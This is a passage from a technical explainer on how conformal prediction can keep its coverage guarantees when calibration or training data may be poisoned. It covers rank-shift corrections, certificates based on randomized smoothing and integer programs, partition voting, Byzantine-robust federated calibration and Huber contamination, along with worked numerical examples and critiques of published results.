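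They also attacked the inputs by repeatedly following the model's gradient to search for the most harmful change to each calibration image within a small Euclidean ball. They then chose which k images to replace with their altered versions. Coverage of the standard method fell only slightly when k was small, but substantially when the attacker could alter every calibration image.

Both results are consistent with the limits on the scores an altered image can reach. When only k images change, coverage falls by at most k/(n + 1), and it may fall by less because a slightly changed image may not score low enough to drop below the threshold. When every image changes, counting untouched points gives no protection because none are left, and the remaining coverage depends on the size of the perturbation ball and the smoothness of the model.

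### Raising the threshold on purpose

Altering calibration data can also help the user. In *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, Qian and Xing (2025) consider an attacker who perturbs the test images so that the true label fits badly and falls out of the prediction set. They propose deliberately perturbing the calibration images in the same way. This raises the calibration scores and therefore the threshold, which makes the prediction sets large enough to keep the true labels of the attacked test images.

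Their analysis assumes a small perturbation and approximates the change in the threshold to first order. Suppose an attack of strength ε raises each point's score by ε times that point's sensitivity, which is the length of the gradient of the true label's probability with respect to the input. The threshold then rises by about ε times the average sensitivity of the points with scores at the threshold. Points with scores far above or below the threshold do not affect it, for the same reason that the exact values of the replaced scores did not matter earlier. Multiplying the rise by the density of clean scores around the threshold gives the change in clean coverage.

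The user does not know how strong the test attack will be, so Qian and Xing vary the strengths of the calibration and test attacks separately. Each attack changes the image in a single step along the gradient, and its strength is the most it may change any pixel. The models are also trained on perturbed images, at various strengths. With a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10 at strength 4/255 (4 of the 255 brightness levels) and test images attacked at 10/255, calibrating at 8/255 gave 89.4% coverage. Calibrating at 16/255 raised coverage to 93.7% and the average prediction set size from 4.4 labels to 5.3.

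If the calibration and test attacks have the same strength, the calibration and test images go through the same process and are exchangeable again, so coverage should return to 90%. Measured coverage was between 89.3% and 91.4% for all five training strengths and both calibration strengths.

Qian and Xing conclude that coverage rises steadily with the strength of the calibration attack, and their ICML 2026 abstract still describes the relationship as monotonic. But their CIFAR-10 results contain exceptions. With test images attacked at 10/255, raising the calibration attack strength from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered coverage from 91.2% to 88.8% for the model trained at 12/255, and from 92.2% to 87.1% for the one trained at 16/255.

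When Qian and Xing calibrated two models on images attacked at 8/255 and tested them on images attacked at only 2/255, coverage was 71% and 67%. The likely reason is that these models found strongly perturbed images easier than mildly perturbed ones. The stronger calibration attack gave them lower scores, so the threshold went down. Anyone who hopes to raise the threshold this way should first check that the perturbation raises the scores of the model in use.

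## Guaranteeing coverage when at most k points were altered

A user who suspects tampering but cannot tell which points are affected can still protect coverage, as long as an attacker could have altered at most k of them. The simplest way is to raise the threshold by as many places in the sorted list of scores as the attacker could have lowered it.

### Moving up the list

The user sets the threshold at the (r + k)-th smallest observed score instead of the r-th. This threshold is never below the clean one. At least r + k observed scores are at or below it, and at most k of those belong to altered points, so at least r belong to unaltered points. Those r scores are also in the clean list, so the r-th smallest clean score can't be higher than the new threshold. Every prediction set therefore contains the set that clean data would have produced, which has coverage of at least 1 − alpha by the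 rank argument.

With 99 calibration points, a 90% target and k = 5, the threshold is the 95th smallest score. If an attacker replaced the five highest scores with values below all the others, the 95th smallest observed score would be the 90th smallest clean score, and coverage would be exactly 90%. If no scores were altered, coverage is 95% and the prediction sets are larger than necessary. Using the 94th smallest score would not be safe, because the same attack would reduce coverage to 89%.

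The same shift covers deletions and insertions. Suppose an attacker deleted five high-scoring records, leaving the user with 99. The original set had 104 records, so its threshold was the 95th smallest score, which is also the 95th smallest of the remaining 99. If the attacker instead inserted five low-scoring records, the original set had 94 records and its threshold was the 86th smallest score, which is now the 91st. Each replacement requires one extra rank, each deletion 1 − alpha of a rank, and each insertion alpha of a rank, so k extra ranks are enough for any mixture of k changes.

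The method gives an infinite threshold when r + k exceeds n. With 99 points and a 90% target, the threshold at k = 9 is the 99th and highest score, and at k = 10 there is no score left to use. No other method can do better unless something limits how far a score can move. If ten points may have been altered, their clean scores could all have been arbitrarily large, and the clean 90th smallest score would then be one of them. A stricter target allows fewer alterations. At 99% coverage, the method tolerates none with 99 calibration points and nine with 999.

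| Assumed k (n = 99, 90% target) | Rank used | Coverage if nobody altered anything | Highest average coverage an attacker can force with k replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 92 | 92% | 94% |
| 4 | 94 | 94% | 98% |
| 5 | 95 | 95% | 100% (infinite threshold) |
| 9 | 99 | 99% | 100% (infinite threshold) |

The last column shows that moving up the list protects coverage but makes it easier for an attacker to inflate the prediction sets, because fewer scores remain above the threshold. The standard method with 99 points breaks down after ten high replacements. With the correction for k = 5, it breaks down after five, which is within the budget the user assumed. Zargarbashi and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their method, which they designed only against attackers who want to reduce coverage.

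If the user guesses k too low, the guarantee weakens gradually. Suppose the attacker altered m points, with m larger than k. At least r + k − m of the scores at or below the threshold then belong to untouched points, so clean coverage is at least

(r + k − m)/(n + 1).

Each altered point beyond the assumed k lowers coverage by at most 1/(n + 1). With 99 calibration points and a 90% target, a user who assumes five alterations and suffers eight still has at least 87% coverage. Overestimating k raises coverage by 1/(n + 1) for each unnecessary rank, but the effect on the size of the sets depends on how widely the top scores are spaced.

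### Searching the clean sets that fit the data

The proof allows an altered point to have had any clean score. A user who knows that the attacker can only change an image slightly, or only swap one label for another, may be able to choose a lower threshold. To find one, Zargarbashi and colleagues search over every dataset that could have been the clean one, given the observed data and the limits on the attacker. They compute the threshold each would produce and use the highest, which is the most cautious on the scale used here.

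In the feature version, a candidate clean set has the same labels as the observed set and differs from it in at most k inputs, each of which lies within a small ball around its observed value. In the label version, the inputs are the same and at most k labels differ.

The guarantee requires the true clean set to be among the candidates searched. If the attacker changed at most k images, each by a Euclidean distance of at most 0.12, then reversing those changes also alters at most k images, each by at most 0.12. The search therefore includes the clean set, and the highest threshold it finds is at least the clean threshold. For binary features, the limits on switching features on and off must be swapped. If the attacker could switch on up to ten features and switch off up to two, the search must allow for switching off up to ten and switching on up to two.

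Trying every candidate is impossible, so Zargarbashi and colleagues write the search as a mixed-integer linear program, in which only some of the variables must be whole numbers. For labels, the program has one yes/no variable for each pair of calibration point and class, so 100 photographs and ten classes give 1,000 variables. The constraints allow exactly one class per point and require at least n − k of the chosen classes to match the recorded labels. A commercial solver finds the exact answer.

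The feature version is harder because the program would have to search through images and run a neural network on each. Zargarbashi and colleagues replace each ball of images with an interval of scores, from the lowest to the highest that any image in the ball could have. The interval may include scores that no image in the ball has, but this can only raise the threshold, so the guarantee still holds. The program needs two yes/no variables per calibration point, one for whether its score is below the threshold and one for whether it changed. Both versions take a few minutes to solve for calibration sets of 100 to 150 points.

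### Bounding a score with random noise

The intervals come from randomized smoothing, which averages an image's score over many copies with added Gaussian noise. An attacker can lower such an average only by a limited amount, so the user can limit how high the clean score might have been. If the observed average is s, the noise has standard deviation σ and the attacker moved the image by at most d, the clean average was at most

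Φ(Φ⁻¹(s) + d/σ).

With σ = 0.25 and d = 0.125, an observed score of 0.10 could have been at most 0.22, and one of 0.80 at most 0.91. At d = 0.25 the limits rise to 0.39 and 0.97.

This bound uses only the average score of the noisy copies, so it has to allow for the worst distribution of scores with that average. Zargarbashi and colleagues tighten it by using the whole distribution. They divide the range from 0 to 1 into bins, find the share of copies scoring at or below each boundary, apply the Gaussian limit to each share, and combine the results into a bound on the average. Suppose an image's average score is 0.5. If every copy scores almost exactly 0.5, the clean average must also have been close to 0.5, while the simpler bound still allows 0.69. If half the copies score 0 and half score 1, the clean average could have been 0.69, so the extra information does not help.

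The user estimates these shares from a finite number of noisy copies, 10,000 per image in the experiments. A valid certificate has to allow for the sampling error, which can loosen the bound considerably. Suppose that every sampled copy of an image scores below 0.3, but the estimated share could be off by 2 percentage points. Up to 2% of all possible copies might then score 1. If the attacker could move the image by one standard deviation of the noise, those 2% could correspond to 15% of the clean image's copies, and the bound on its score rises from 0.30 to 0.40. Label certificates need no noise, so they don't need this allowance.

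### When the search beats the rank shift

Zargarbashi and colleagues leave faster algorithms to future work, but two sorted lists give the same answer as their programs. For each calibration point, take the observed score and the highest score the point could have had when clean. The threshold from the search is the smaller of

- the (r + k)-th smallest observed score, and
- the r-th smallest of the highest possible scores.

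The clean threshold can be as high as t only if at most r − 1 clean scores are below t. Undoing k changes raises at most k scores from below t to t or above, so t cannot exceed the (r + k)-th smallest observed score. No clean score exceeds its own upper limit, so t also cannot exceed the r-th smallest limit. Any t that satisfies both bounds is possible, because enough of the scores below t have limits of at least t that raising k or fewer of them can leave at most r − 1 below t.

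The first quantity is the rank shift, so the search never gives a higher threshold than the rank shift does. It gives a lower one only when the limits on individual scores are tight. Suppose that the 90th smallest of 99 observed scores is 0.80 and the 95th is 0.98. For k = 5, the rank shift sets the threshold at 0.98, so a label needs an average predicted probability of 2% to enter a prediction set. With σ = 0.25 and d = 0.125, the 90th smallest limit is 0.91, so the search lowers the threshold to 0.91 and a label needs 9%. If the 95th score had been 0.86, the rank shift would already have given the lower threshold, and adding noise would not have helped.

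The formula also shows that the search rarely helps against label flips. A photograph's highest possible score is the score of its least likely label. That score is close to 1 for nearly every photograph, so the r-th smallest limit is also close to 1. The search improves on the rank shift only if the user can rule out some flips, for instance because no annotator would record a cat as a lorry.

Bounds on input noise matter most when k is large. If the attacker may have slightly altered every calibration image, the rank shift gives an infinite threshold, but the r-th smallest limit is still finite and usable.

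An attacker might also have altered up to k points completely and all the others slightly. By the same counting argument as before, the safe threshold is then the (r + k)-th smallest of the upper limits. Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, derive a similar rule for clean calibration data and test points that have drifted. They allow a share ρ of the test distribution to move anywhere and the rest to move a short distance. *When Environments Shift* (2026), which applies the result to safe planning, gives the threshold as the calibration quantile at level 1 − alpha + ρ, plus the largest change in score that the short moves can cause. Here ρ corresponds to k/n.

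The guarantee can also cover altered test images. Zargarbashi and colleagues first raise the threshold to allow for poisoned calibration data, then include any label whose score could have been below that threshold before someone perturbed the test image. The two steps are independent, so the guarantee holds under both attacks at once, but each step adds labels to the prediction sets.

### What it costs on images

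Zargarbashi and colleagues tested both versions on CIFAR-10. They do not state the target coverage for their poisoning results, but the standard method reached 89.7% on clean data, which suggests a target of 90%.

For label flips, they calibrated with budgets of k = 1 and k = 2 and attacked with the same number of flips. Coverage under attack was 90.0% for one flip and 90.1% for two, which restores the coverage that the standard method lost. On clean data, the robust sets covered 91.6% and 92.3%. The average set grew from 1.41 labels without protection to 1.58 for k = 1 and 1.62 for k = 2, and the paper concludes that protecting against a few label flips adds little to set size.

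These results are about what the rank shift should produce. The worst attack moves the threshold down by k places and the correction moves it back up by k, so coverage under attack should land on the target, and it did. On clean data, each assumed flip should add between 0.7 and 1.0 points of coverage for calibration sets of this size. The second assumed flip added 0.7 points, but the first added 1.9, probably because of the same rounding mismatch that may have exaggerated the damage from the first flip in the attack.

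The prediction sets grow only slightly at the small budgets tested. One or two wrong labels out of 100 to 150 is at most 2%, less than the average error rate of 3.4% that Romano cited for widely used datasets. Protecting against five wrong labels among 100 would require a threshold five places higher in the sorted list of scores, where the scores are usually much further apart, so the sets would usually grow more.

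The feature experiments used budgets of three images and of the whole calibration set.

| Largest change per image | Images the attacker may change | Coverage | Average set size | Average set size without the sampling allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 3 | 94.6% | 1.84 | 1.83 |
| 0.12 | All | 97.7% | 3.17 | 2.47 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 94.0% | 1.76 | 1.75 |
| 0.25 | All | 99.6% | 7.32 | 4.48 |

In the worst case, the average prediction set contains 7.32 of the ten classes, which is of little use. Without the sampling allowance, the average is 4.48. With the smaller radius, protecting the entire calibration set gives an average of about 3.2 labels per image, which may be tolerable. The unprotected sets in the label experiment average 1.41.

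The two rows for three altered images are nearly identical, and the sampling allowance barely changes either. The formula predicts this if the rank shift sets the threshold, because the observed scores don't depend on the radius. The slightly smaller sets at the larger radius must come from some difference between the runs, since a stronger attacker can never justify a lower threshold on the same data. With three altered images, then, the user could have skipped the bounds and used the observed score three ranks higher as the threshold.

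The measured coverage of 94.0% and 94.6% is higher than expected. Three extra ranks should add only 2 to 3 points at this sample size, so a 90% target should give about 93%. Either the rounding rule raised the coverage or the target for these runs was above 90%.

At radius 0.12, the noise bound for a fully altered calibration set gave 97.7% coverage. If the target was 90%, the rank shift reaches 97.7% at around eight altered points out of 100, and it can handle at most nine. For a calibration set this small, the noise bounds are therefore useful mainly when too many points are altered for the rank shift to give a finite threshold. Zargarbashi and colleagues also attacked every calibration image with a gradient search, and the robust sets kept their coverage above the target.

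### Where k comes from

The value of k has to come from knowledge of how the calibration data were collected, because an attacker who swaps a few high scores for low ones leaves a list that looks like any other sample. For example, if one contractor labelled eight of the 99 records and the other 91 are trustworthy, k is eight.

An audit can also provide an upper limit on k. Suppose a supervisor checks 30 of the 99 records, chosen at random, against a trusted source and finds nothing wrong. If eight records were false, the chance of missing all of them would be about 5%, so the supervisor can take k = 7 with roughly 95% confidence and use the 97th smallest score. The audit would not detect deleted records, and it would detect altered inputs only if the originals still exist.

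Once 30 records are verified, the user could calibrate on those alone. Setting the threshold at the 28th smallest of the 30 scores gives an average coverage of 90.3% without any assumption about k, compared with 97% for the corrected threshold if the other records are clean. The drawback is that about 15% of clean calibration sets with 30 points give coverage below 85%. The better option depends on whether the user is more worried about large prediction sets or about low coverage from an unlucky calibration sample.

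The certificate's 90% is an average over calibration sets, like the original guarantee, so coverage can still fall below 90% for a particular set. Under the worst attack, the realised coverage has the same Beta(90, 10) distribution as the standard method on clean data. Protecting against both an attack and an unlucky sample requires adding the two corrections. With 99 points, the 95th smallest score guards against most unlucky samples, but allowing for five altered points as well would require the 100th, which does not exist. With 999 points, rank 918 gives at least 90% coverage for about 97% of calibration sets, and allowing for five altered points raises the rank to 923. The two corrections together raise average coverage on clean data by only 2.3 points.

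Larger calibration sets help as long as k doesn't grow with them. But if the attacker controls a fixed share of the data, more data brings more altered points, and the loss of coverage stays the same. Zargarbashi and colleagues note that integer programs are generally slow to solve, and that theirs finish in reasonable time because the calibration sets are small. The two-list formula needs only sorting, so it works for large sets too.

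The guarantee also holds only on average over test points. Raising the threshold never removes a label from anyone's prediction set, so no group of patients has lower coverage than clean calibration would have given it. But if clean calibration would have covered a minority group only 60% of the time, that group is not guaranteed more than 60%. Scholten and Günnemann offer a different kind of guarantee, which applies to each individual prediction set.

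### Later certificates

Most follow-up work in 2025 and 2026 deals with perturbed test images and assumes clean calibration data. Two of the follow-ups, both from the same research group, greatly reduce the computation robust prediction needs. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) replaces the separate bound for every point with one bound for the whole procedure. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) needs only one noisy copy of each input, where the 2024 method used 10,000. Neither gives a lower threshold for a calibration set with k altered points.

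If an attacker can give the altered points any score, better algorithms cannot lower the rank shift. If the attacker can change inputs only slightly, the two-list formula suggests that tighter limits on each score would lower the threshold, at least when k is large. Zargarbashi and colleagues note that their poisoning guarantee does not depend on how the user obtains those limits, so smoothing is only one option. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) lists other methods already used against perturbed test inputs, including software that verifies a network's outputs and networks designed to limit how fast their outputs can change. These methods would avoid the sampling allowance that added nearly three labels to the average set in the worst case above.

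Other recent work concerns dishonest participants rather than altered records. To defend federated calibration, Kang and colleagues try to identify malicious clients by comparing the score histograms that clients submit. Dubey, Guha and Huo (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated RAG via Aligned Calibration and Fixed-Membership Conformal Prediction*, point out that such defences protect calibration but not the scores that participants send later, when the system answers real questions. In their setting, K institutions hold separate document collections. Each institution scores the candidate answers to a question, and a central hub averages the scores. At most A institutions may lie, during calibration, during use or both.

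The method follows the same logic as the search over clean datasets. Any group of at least K − A institutions could be the honest one, so the hub considers them all. For each group, it computes a threshold from the group's average calibration scores. It keeps a candidate answer if at least one group would accept it using that group's own threshold and scores. The real honest group is always among those considered, which guarantees coverage whatever the dishonest institutions report. Requiring the same group in both steps excludes answers that no single group supports. In one example, the question is which dry material conducts electricity, and 14 of 16 institutions report honestly. Simpler rules, which let the group assumed to be honest change between calibration and use, keep both copper and wood, while this method keeps only copper.

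The hub has to check 137 groups when there are 16 institutions and at most two liars, and 43,745 when there are 64 institutions and at most three liars. In simulations where the liars always sent the highest possible score, raising the assumed number of liars from two to six added about a fifth of an answer to the average prediction set, compared with about one answer for a simpler robust method. Dubey and colleagues also prove that if institutions fail at random, so that no fixed limit is certain to hold, the guaranteed coverage drops only by the probability that more of them fail than the user assumed.

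All of this assumes that the calibration questions and their recorded answers are correct. Dubey and colleagues exclude poisoned calibration data, and a wrong answer in the hub's file would affect every institution's score for that question. To guard against k such questions as well, the hub could raise the rank by k when it computes each group's threshold, since the counting argument applies to the honest group's average scores as well as to a single model's scores.

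## Splitting the calibration data and taking a vote

The rank-shift certificate protects average coverage over all test inputs. A doctor looking at one patient's prediction set may instead want to know whether a few bad calibration records could have changed that set. Scholten and Günnemann offer guarantees for individual sets. They split the calibration data into parts, compute a prediction set from each part, and keep the labels that enough of these sets contain.

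### A guarantee for one prediction set

Scholten and Günnemann certify prediction sets for coverage reliability (no attack within the budget can remove a label from the set) and size reliability (no such attack can add one). A set with both properties is robust. They check each input separately, so with the same calibration data, one patient's set may be certified while another's may not be.

Neither property guarantees that the set contains the right answer. If clean calibration gives the set {flu, bronchitis} for a patient with pneumonia, the set can be robust and still wrong. An empty set is always coverage reliable, since there are no labels to remove from it.

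Average coverage has the opposite weakness. The certificate of Zargarbashi and colleagues keeps it at 90%, but one patient's prediction set can still change. The training-data attack by Li and colleagues removed labels from its targets' sets in this way.

### Hashing, calibrating and voting

The method first assigns each calibration point to a partition with a hash function, a fixed rule that turns the input into a whole number. For images, Scholten and Günnemann add up the pixel values, divide by the number of partitions and use the remainder, so an image's partition depends only on the image. If they had split the file into consecutive blocks, deleting the first record would have moved one record across every boundary and changed every partition.

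The hash ignores the label, so flipping an image's label affects only the partition that contains the image. Editing an image can change its remainder and move it from one partition to another, so an edit counts as two units of the attacker's budget.

Each partition then produces its own threshold by the usual rule. In their main experiment, they split 1,000 calibration images into 22 partitions of about 45. With 45 scores and alpha = 0.1, the usual threshold is the 42nd smallest score. A test image therefore gets 22 prediction sets, and each set counts as one vote for every label it contains.

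To decide how many votes a label needs, Scholten and Günnemann treat the 22 sets as independent, each with at least a 90% chance of containing the true label. If the chance is exactly 90%, the number of votes for the true label follows a binomial distribution. They set the cutoff T to the largest number for which the chance of the true label getting T or fewer votes is at most alpha. The chance of 17 or fewer votes is 6.2%, and the chance of 18 or fewer is 17.2%, so T is 17. A label must get more than T votes, so it needs at least 18.

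An altered point changes the votes of at most one partition. A label in all 22 sets keeps at least 18 votes after four altered points, so it stays in the final set. After five it might have only 17. In general, with a budget of b units, a prediction set is

- coverage reliable if every label in it has more than T + b votes, and
- size reliable if every label outside it has at most T − b votes.

| Partitions (alpha = 0.1) | Votes needed | Budget that a label with every vote survives | Budget that cannot add a label with no votes | Fewest calibration points |
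|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 7 | 90 |
| 22 | 18 | 4 | 17 | 198 |
| 40 | 34 | 6 | 33 | 360 |
| 100 | 86 | 14 | 85 | 900 |

An attacker needs a much smaller budget to remove a label than to add one because the vote requires a large majority. The attacker must change the votes of five partitions to remove a unanimous label, but 18 to add a label that no partition supports.

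The last column comes from the rule that a partition needs at least 1/alpha − 1 points to have a finite threshold, which is nine at a 90% target and 99 at a 99% target. An attacker could delete points from the smallest partition until it falls below that number, so Scholten and Günnemann require it to have at least 1/alpha − 1 + b points. At a 90% target, 22 equal partitions and a budget of b = 4 require 286 calibration points. Hashing produces unequal partitions, so a real dataset needs more. This condition would probably be unnecessary if a partition with too few points got an infinite threshold, which is the usual convention. That partition would then vote for every label, and the attacker would still have affected only that partition.

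The method helps little when the calibration set is small. With 99 points, no label can be guaranteed to survive more than two alterations, because a guarantee for three requires 12 partitions of at least 12 points each, or 144 points.

The certificates also require a score that always gives the same result for the same input. Adaptive prediction sets normally use a random number, which Scholten and Günnemann replace with one computed from the image's pixels, so two patients with identical scans get identical sets.

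### Reading the certificate on a suspect file

The experiments start from a clean calibration set and work out what a later attack could do. For someone who suspects that the calibration set is already poisoned, the certificates instead limit what the attacker could have done, provided the clean set lies within the attack budget of the suspect one. If a prediction set is size-reliable, the attacker has not removed any labels from it, because switching to the clean data could not add any. If it is coverage-reliable, the attacker has not added any labels.

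A doctor who is afraid of missing the true diagnosis should therefore check size reliability. Suppose an attacker has pushed a diagnosis from 19 votes down to 17, which drops it from the set. With a budget of four, size reliability requires every label outside the set to have at most 13 votes. The dropped diagnosis has 17, so the set fails the test and the doctor knows that a diagnosis may be missing.

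### How many sets earned the certificate

Scholten and Günnemann tested the method on CIFAR-10 with ResNet18, a small image classifier. They calibrated on 1,000 images, tested on 9,000 others, and averaged the results over five trained models with five calibration splits each. The score was based on the classifier's probability for the label, and the target coverage was 90%.

With 22 partitions, clean coverage was 90.2% and the average prediction set contained 0.94 labels. For a budget of four, more than 93% of the prediction sets were coverage reliable, which under the voting rule means that every label in the set had all 22 votes. For a budget of 15, more than 87% were size reliable, which means that no label outside the set had more than two votes. The partitions therefore agree on most images, as one would expect from an accurate classifier on an easy dataset.

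The average set size is below one label, so at least 6% of the sets must have been empty. Empty sets count as coverage reliable by definition, so part of the 93% consists of sets that give the user no answer. An empty set still indicates that the model is unsure, but its reliability is trivial because it has no labels to lose.

On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the average set stayed below four labels with up to 26 partitions. More partitions raise the certified budgets only up to a point. Splitting the 1,000 images into 40 partitions leaves an average of 25 in each, and the smallest will typically have about 15. The size condition then fails once the budget exceeds about six. Scholten and Günnemann found that size reliability falls again when there are too many partitions, and they also attribute this to the partitions being too small.

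### Does the vote keep 90% coverage?

Scholten and Günnemann state a theorem that the voted sets cover the true label of a clean test point with probability at least 1 − alpha. Their proof treats the 22 sets' hits and misses as independent, on the grounds that each set comes from a separate part of the calibration data.

The 22 thresholds are independent, but all 22 sets are built for the same test point. If the model is confidently wrong about an image, the true label has a very high score and nearly every set misses it. In the binomial model, the chance that all 22 sets miss is 1 in 10²², but with partitions of 45 points it happens for about 2.7% of images. The hits are independent only once the test point is fixed, and their probability is then close to 100% for easy images and close to zero for the hardest ones, rather than 90%.

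Scholten and Günnemann build on a voting argument by Gasparin and Ramdas and correct its cutoff, which would have required 19 votes. The argument holds for sets built from separate data to cover one fixed quantity, such as 22 confidence intervals for the same physical constant. But a test label is random, and all the sets are checked against the same draw.

The true coverage is not hard to work out, although the paper does not do so. All the sets use the same score, so a label gets at least 18 votes exactly when its score is at or below the fifth smallest of the 22 thresholds. The vote is therefore equivalent to a single threshold. The realised coverage of each partition's threshold follows a Beta distribution, here Beta(42, 4), and the 22 values are independent. Clean coverage is the expected value of the fifth smallest. Equivalently, it is 1 minus the expected 18th smallest of 22 independent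 draws from Beta(4, 42), the distribution of a partition's miss rate:

coverage = 1 − ∫ P(Bin(22, G(w)) ≤ 17) dw, with w running from 0 to 1,

where G is the cumulative distribution function of Beta(4, 42) and Bin(22, p) is the number of successes in 22 independent trials with success probability p. Numerical integration gives 88.2%, which is below the 90% in the theorem.

The shortfall comes from requiring a large majority. Each partition's threshold gives 91.3% coverage on average, but the vote uses the fifth smallest of the 22 thresholds, which is lower than a typical one. Larger partitions give thresholds that are closer together, so the shortfall shrinks. With 10,000 calibration points and 22 partitions, coverage would be about 89%.

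The measured 90.2% is higher than 88.2%, and the paper's formula for the partition thresholds may explain why. Scholten and Günnemann use conformity scores, for which high means a good fit, and take the quantile at level ⌊alpha(n + 1) − 1⌋/n, with the brackets rounding down. For 45 points this is 3/45. If the quantile at that level is the third smallest conformity score, the threshold is one rank more cautious than the usual fourth smallest. Each partition then covers 93.5% on average, and the same integral gives 90.8% for the vote. Uneven partition sizes move both results by a few tenths of a point, so 90.2% fits the third smallest score much better than the fourth. Many software libraries interpolate or round quantiles in their own way, so settling the question would take the code, which is linked from the project page of the TUM Data Analytics and Machine Learning Group.

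The measured coverage is also evidence against the independence assumption. Scholten and Günnemann repeated the calibration 100 times with 10 and with 20 partitions and found that coverage stayed close to 90%, which they took as a sign of statistical efficiency. If the hits were independent, coverage would have been at least 93.8%, and about 98.8% with the cautious rank.

The extra rank compensates for the error in this experiment, but the proof does not guarantee that it always will. One could instead keep the usual rank and lower the vote cutoff. With 22 partitions of 45 points, requiring 15 votes gives 90.1% coverage. A label with every vote would then stay in the prediction set after up to seven points are altered, rather than four. However, a label with no votes would be certain to stay out only if at most 14 points are altered, rather than 17.

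The reliability certificates do not depend on any of this. They only count how many votes an attacker can change, and the count is correct whatever the clean coverage is.

### What a single threshold already guarantees

The certificate assumes that an attacker who alters one point in a partition controls that partition's threshold completely, but one altered point moves the threshold by only one rank, from the 42nd smallest score to the 41st or the 43rd. An attacker would have to alter four points to make the threshold infinite.

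The same counting gives a certificate for ordinary split conformal prediction, without partitions. With 1,000 calibration points, the threshold is the 901st smallest score. An attacker with a budget of four can move it only between the 897th and the 905th. A prediction set is therefore coverage reliable if all its labels score at or below the 897th smallest calibration score. By the rank argument, the true label's score falls between the 897th and the 901st for only about 0.4% of test images.

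Wrong labels can also fall into that band, but they would have to do so for more than 6% of images to bring the share of coverage-reliable sets down to 93%. This is very unlikely, because the voted sets contain only about four wrong labels per 100 images in total, and the ordinary sets probably contain a similar number. For a budget of 15, the threshold can rise at most to the 916th smallest score, and the true label's score lies between the original threshold and that score for 1.5% of images. For ordinary sets to lack a size certificate as often as the 13% of voted sets that may lack one, an implausible number of wrong labels would again have to fall in this range.

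The vote does worse because small partitions have noisy thresholds. The certificate for a budget of four protects only labels that score at or below the smallest of the 22 thresholds. With the cautious rank, the true label scores between the smallest and the fifth smallest threshold for about 6% of images, which accounts for most of the sets that had no certificate.

A calibration quantile is already hard to move, and splitting the data makes it easier. To put every label in every set, an attacker has to alter 100 of the 1,000 points under the ordinary method but only 72 under the vote, four in each of 18 partitions of 45 points with the usual rank. Scholten and Günnemann do not make this comparison. Their framework counts a whole partition as lost once one of its points is altered, so splitting the data appears to create the protection.

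### Poisoned training data and a later defence

Splitting is better justified for training data, because one bad example can change a model in ways that are hard to bound. Scholten and Günnemann divide the training set by the same kind of hash, train a separate classifier on each part, and score a label by the share of classifiers that choose it. They pass the shares through a softmax function, which keeps the prediction sets from growing too large. One poisoned example can change only one classifier's vote, which limits how far the score of any calibration or test point can move. With 100 classifiers on CIFAR-10 and clean calibration data, coverage was 90.7%, the average set had 3.18 labels, and a little over 34% of sets were coverage reliable when the attacker could alter four training points. Combining this score with a vote over 40 calibration partitions gave an average of 3.41 labels,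 and about 31% of sets were coverage reliable against three altered points in each of the training and calibration sets. Training the 100 small models took 2.4 hours, against 2.6 for one large model. But on CIFAR-100, splitting the training data into only ten parts cut each classifier's accuracy from at least 70% to about 30%, and the prediction sets averaged more than 42 of the 100 labels. With 100 parts, starting from models pretrained on ImageNet reduced the average to about 18 labels, but the guarantee then covers only the data used for fine-tuning.

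The training certificate also covers a case in which the rank argument fails. An attacker who knows the calibration set can poison the training data so that the model does unusually well on those particular points. The calibration scores are then lower than the scores of new inputs, so the threshold is too low even though the calibration data is unchanged.

Later work on classifiers suggests that the training side could take less computation. Certificates of this kind treat each classifier as a black box that one bad example can change completely, the same pessimistic assumption as in the calibration vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues) instead uses knowledge of how the individual classifiers respond to flipped labels, and certifies up to 26.5% more label flips with 100 times fewer partitions.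 Its guarantee covers a single predicted class, so using it here would still require extending it to the scores behind a prediction set.

Yuxin Yang, Qiang Li and colleagues presented another partition-and-vote method, the ensemble conformal predictor (EnCP), at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2026. Zhang and colleagues describe it as a defence against a bounded number of poisoned samples in the training or calibration data. If EnCP sets its voting cutoff by assuming that separately calibrated prediction sets contain the true label independently of one another, its coverage on clean data needs the same correction.

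## Contamination by a fixed fraction and the limits of robust quantiles

The certificates described so far protect against an adversary who chooses which calibration points to alter. In many calibration sets, however, a random fraction ε of the records comes from a bad source. Under this model, called Huber contamination, the user loses much less coverage than under an adversary and needs a much smaller correction, no matter how unusual the bad records are.

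### The bound on the miss rate

The standard method still guarantees coverage of at least 1 − alpha for test points drawn from the mixture of clean data and the bad source Q. Clean coverage is lowest when the prediction sets contain the recorded label of every point from Q. In that case,

(1 − ε) × clean coverage + ε ≥ 1 − alpha,

so the miss rate on clean data is at most

alpha/(1 − ε).

With a 90% target, the miss rate is at most 10.5% when 5% of the calibration data is contaminated, 12.5% when a fifth is, and 20% when half is. Barber and colleagues prove the bound in a more general setting, where each calibration point may have its own contaminating distribution as long as the points are independent.

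To restore the target, the user replaces alpha with alpha(1 − ε). The miss rate is then at most alpha(1 − ε)/(1 − ε) = alpha. With alpha = 0.1, 99 calibration points and 5% contamination, the adjusted alpha is 0.095, and the threshold moves from the 90th smallest score to the 91st. Shifting the rank to allow for five altered points would move it to the 95th.

The correction requires an upper limit on ε, but a wrong guess does little harm. A user who assumes 5% when the true share is 10% has a miss rate of at most 0.095/0.9, or 10.6%. The bound averages over the random number of bad points, so it needs no cap on the number in a particular calibration set.

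Zhang and colleagues show that the correction cannot be smaller without further assumptions. Their example has no features, clean outcomes that follow a standard normal distribution, and a model that always predicts zero. Every contaminated record has an outcome of zero, so its score is zero. In a large calibration set, the clean miss rate approaches alpha′/(1 − ε), where alpha′ is the value the user gives the method. Any alpha′ above alpha(1 − ε) therefore leaves clean coverage below the target once the calibration set is large enough. In a small set, different values of alpha′ can give the same threshold because the rank is rounded up. With 99 points, every alpha′ from 0.09 up to just below 0.1 gives the 91st smallest score.

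### Random positions and chosen positions

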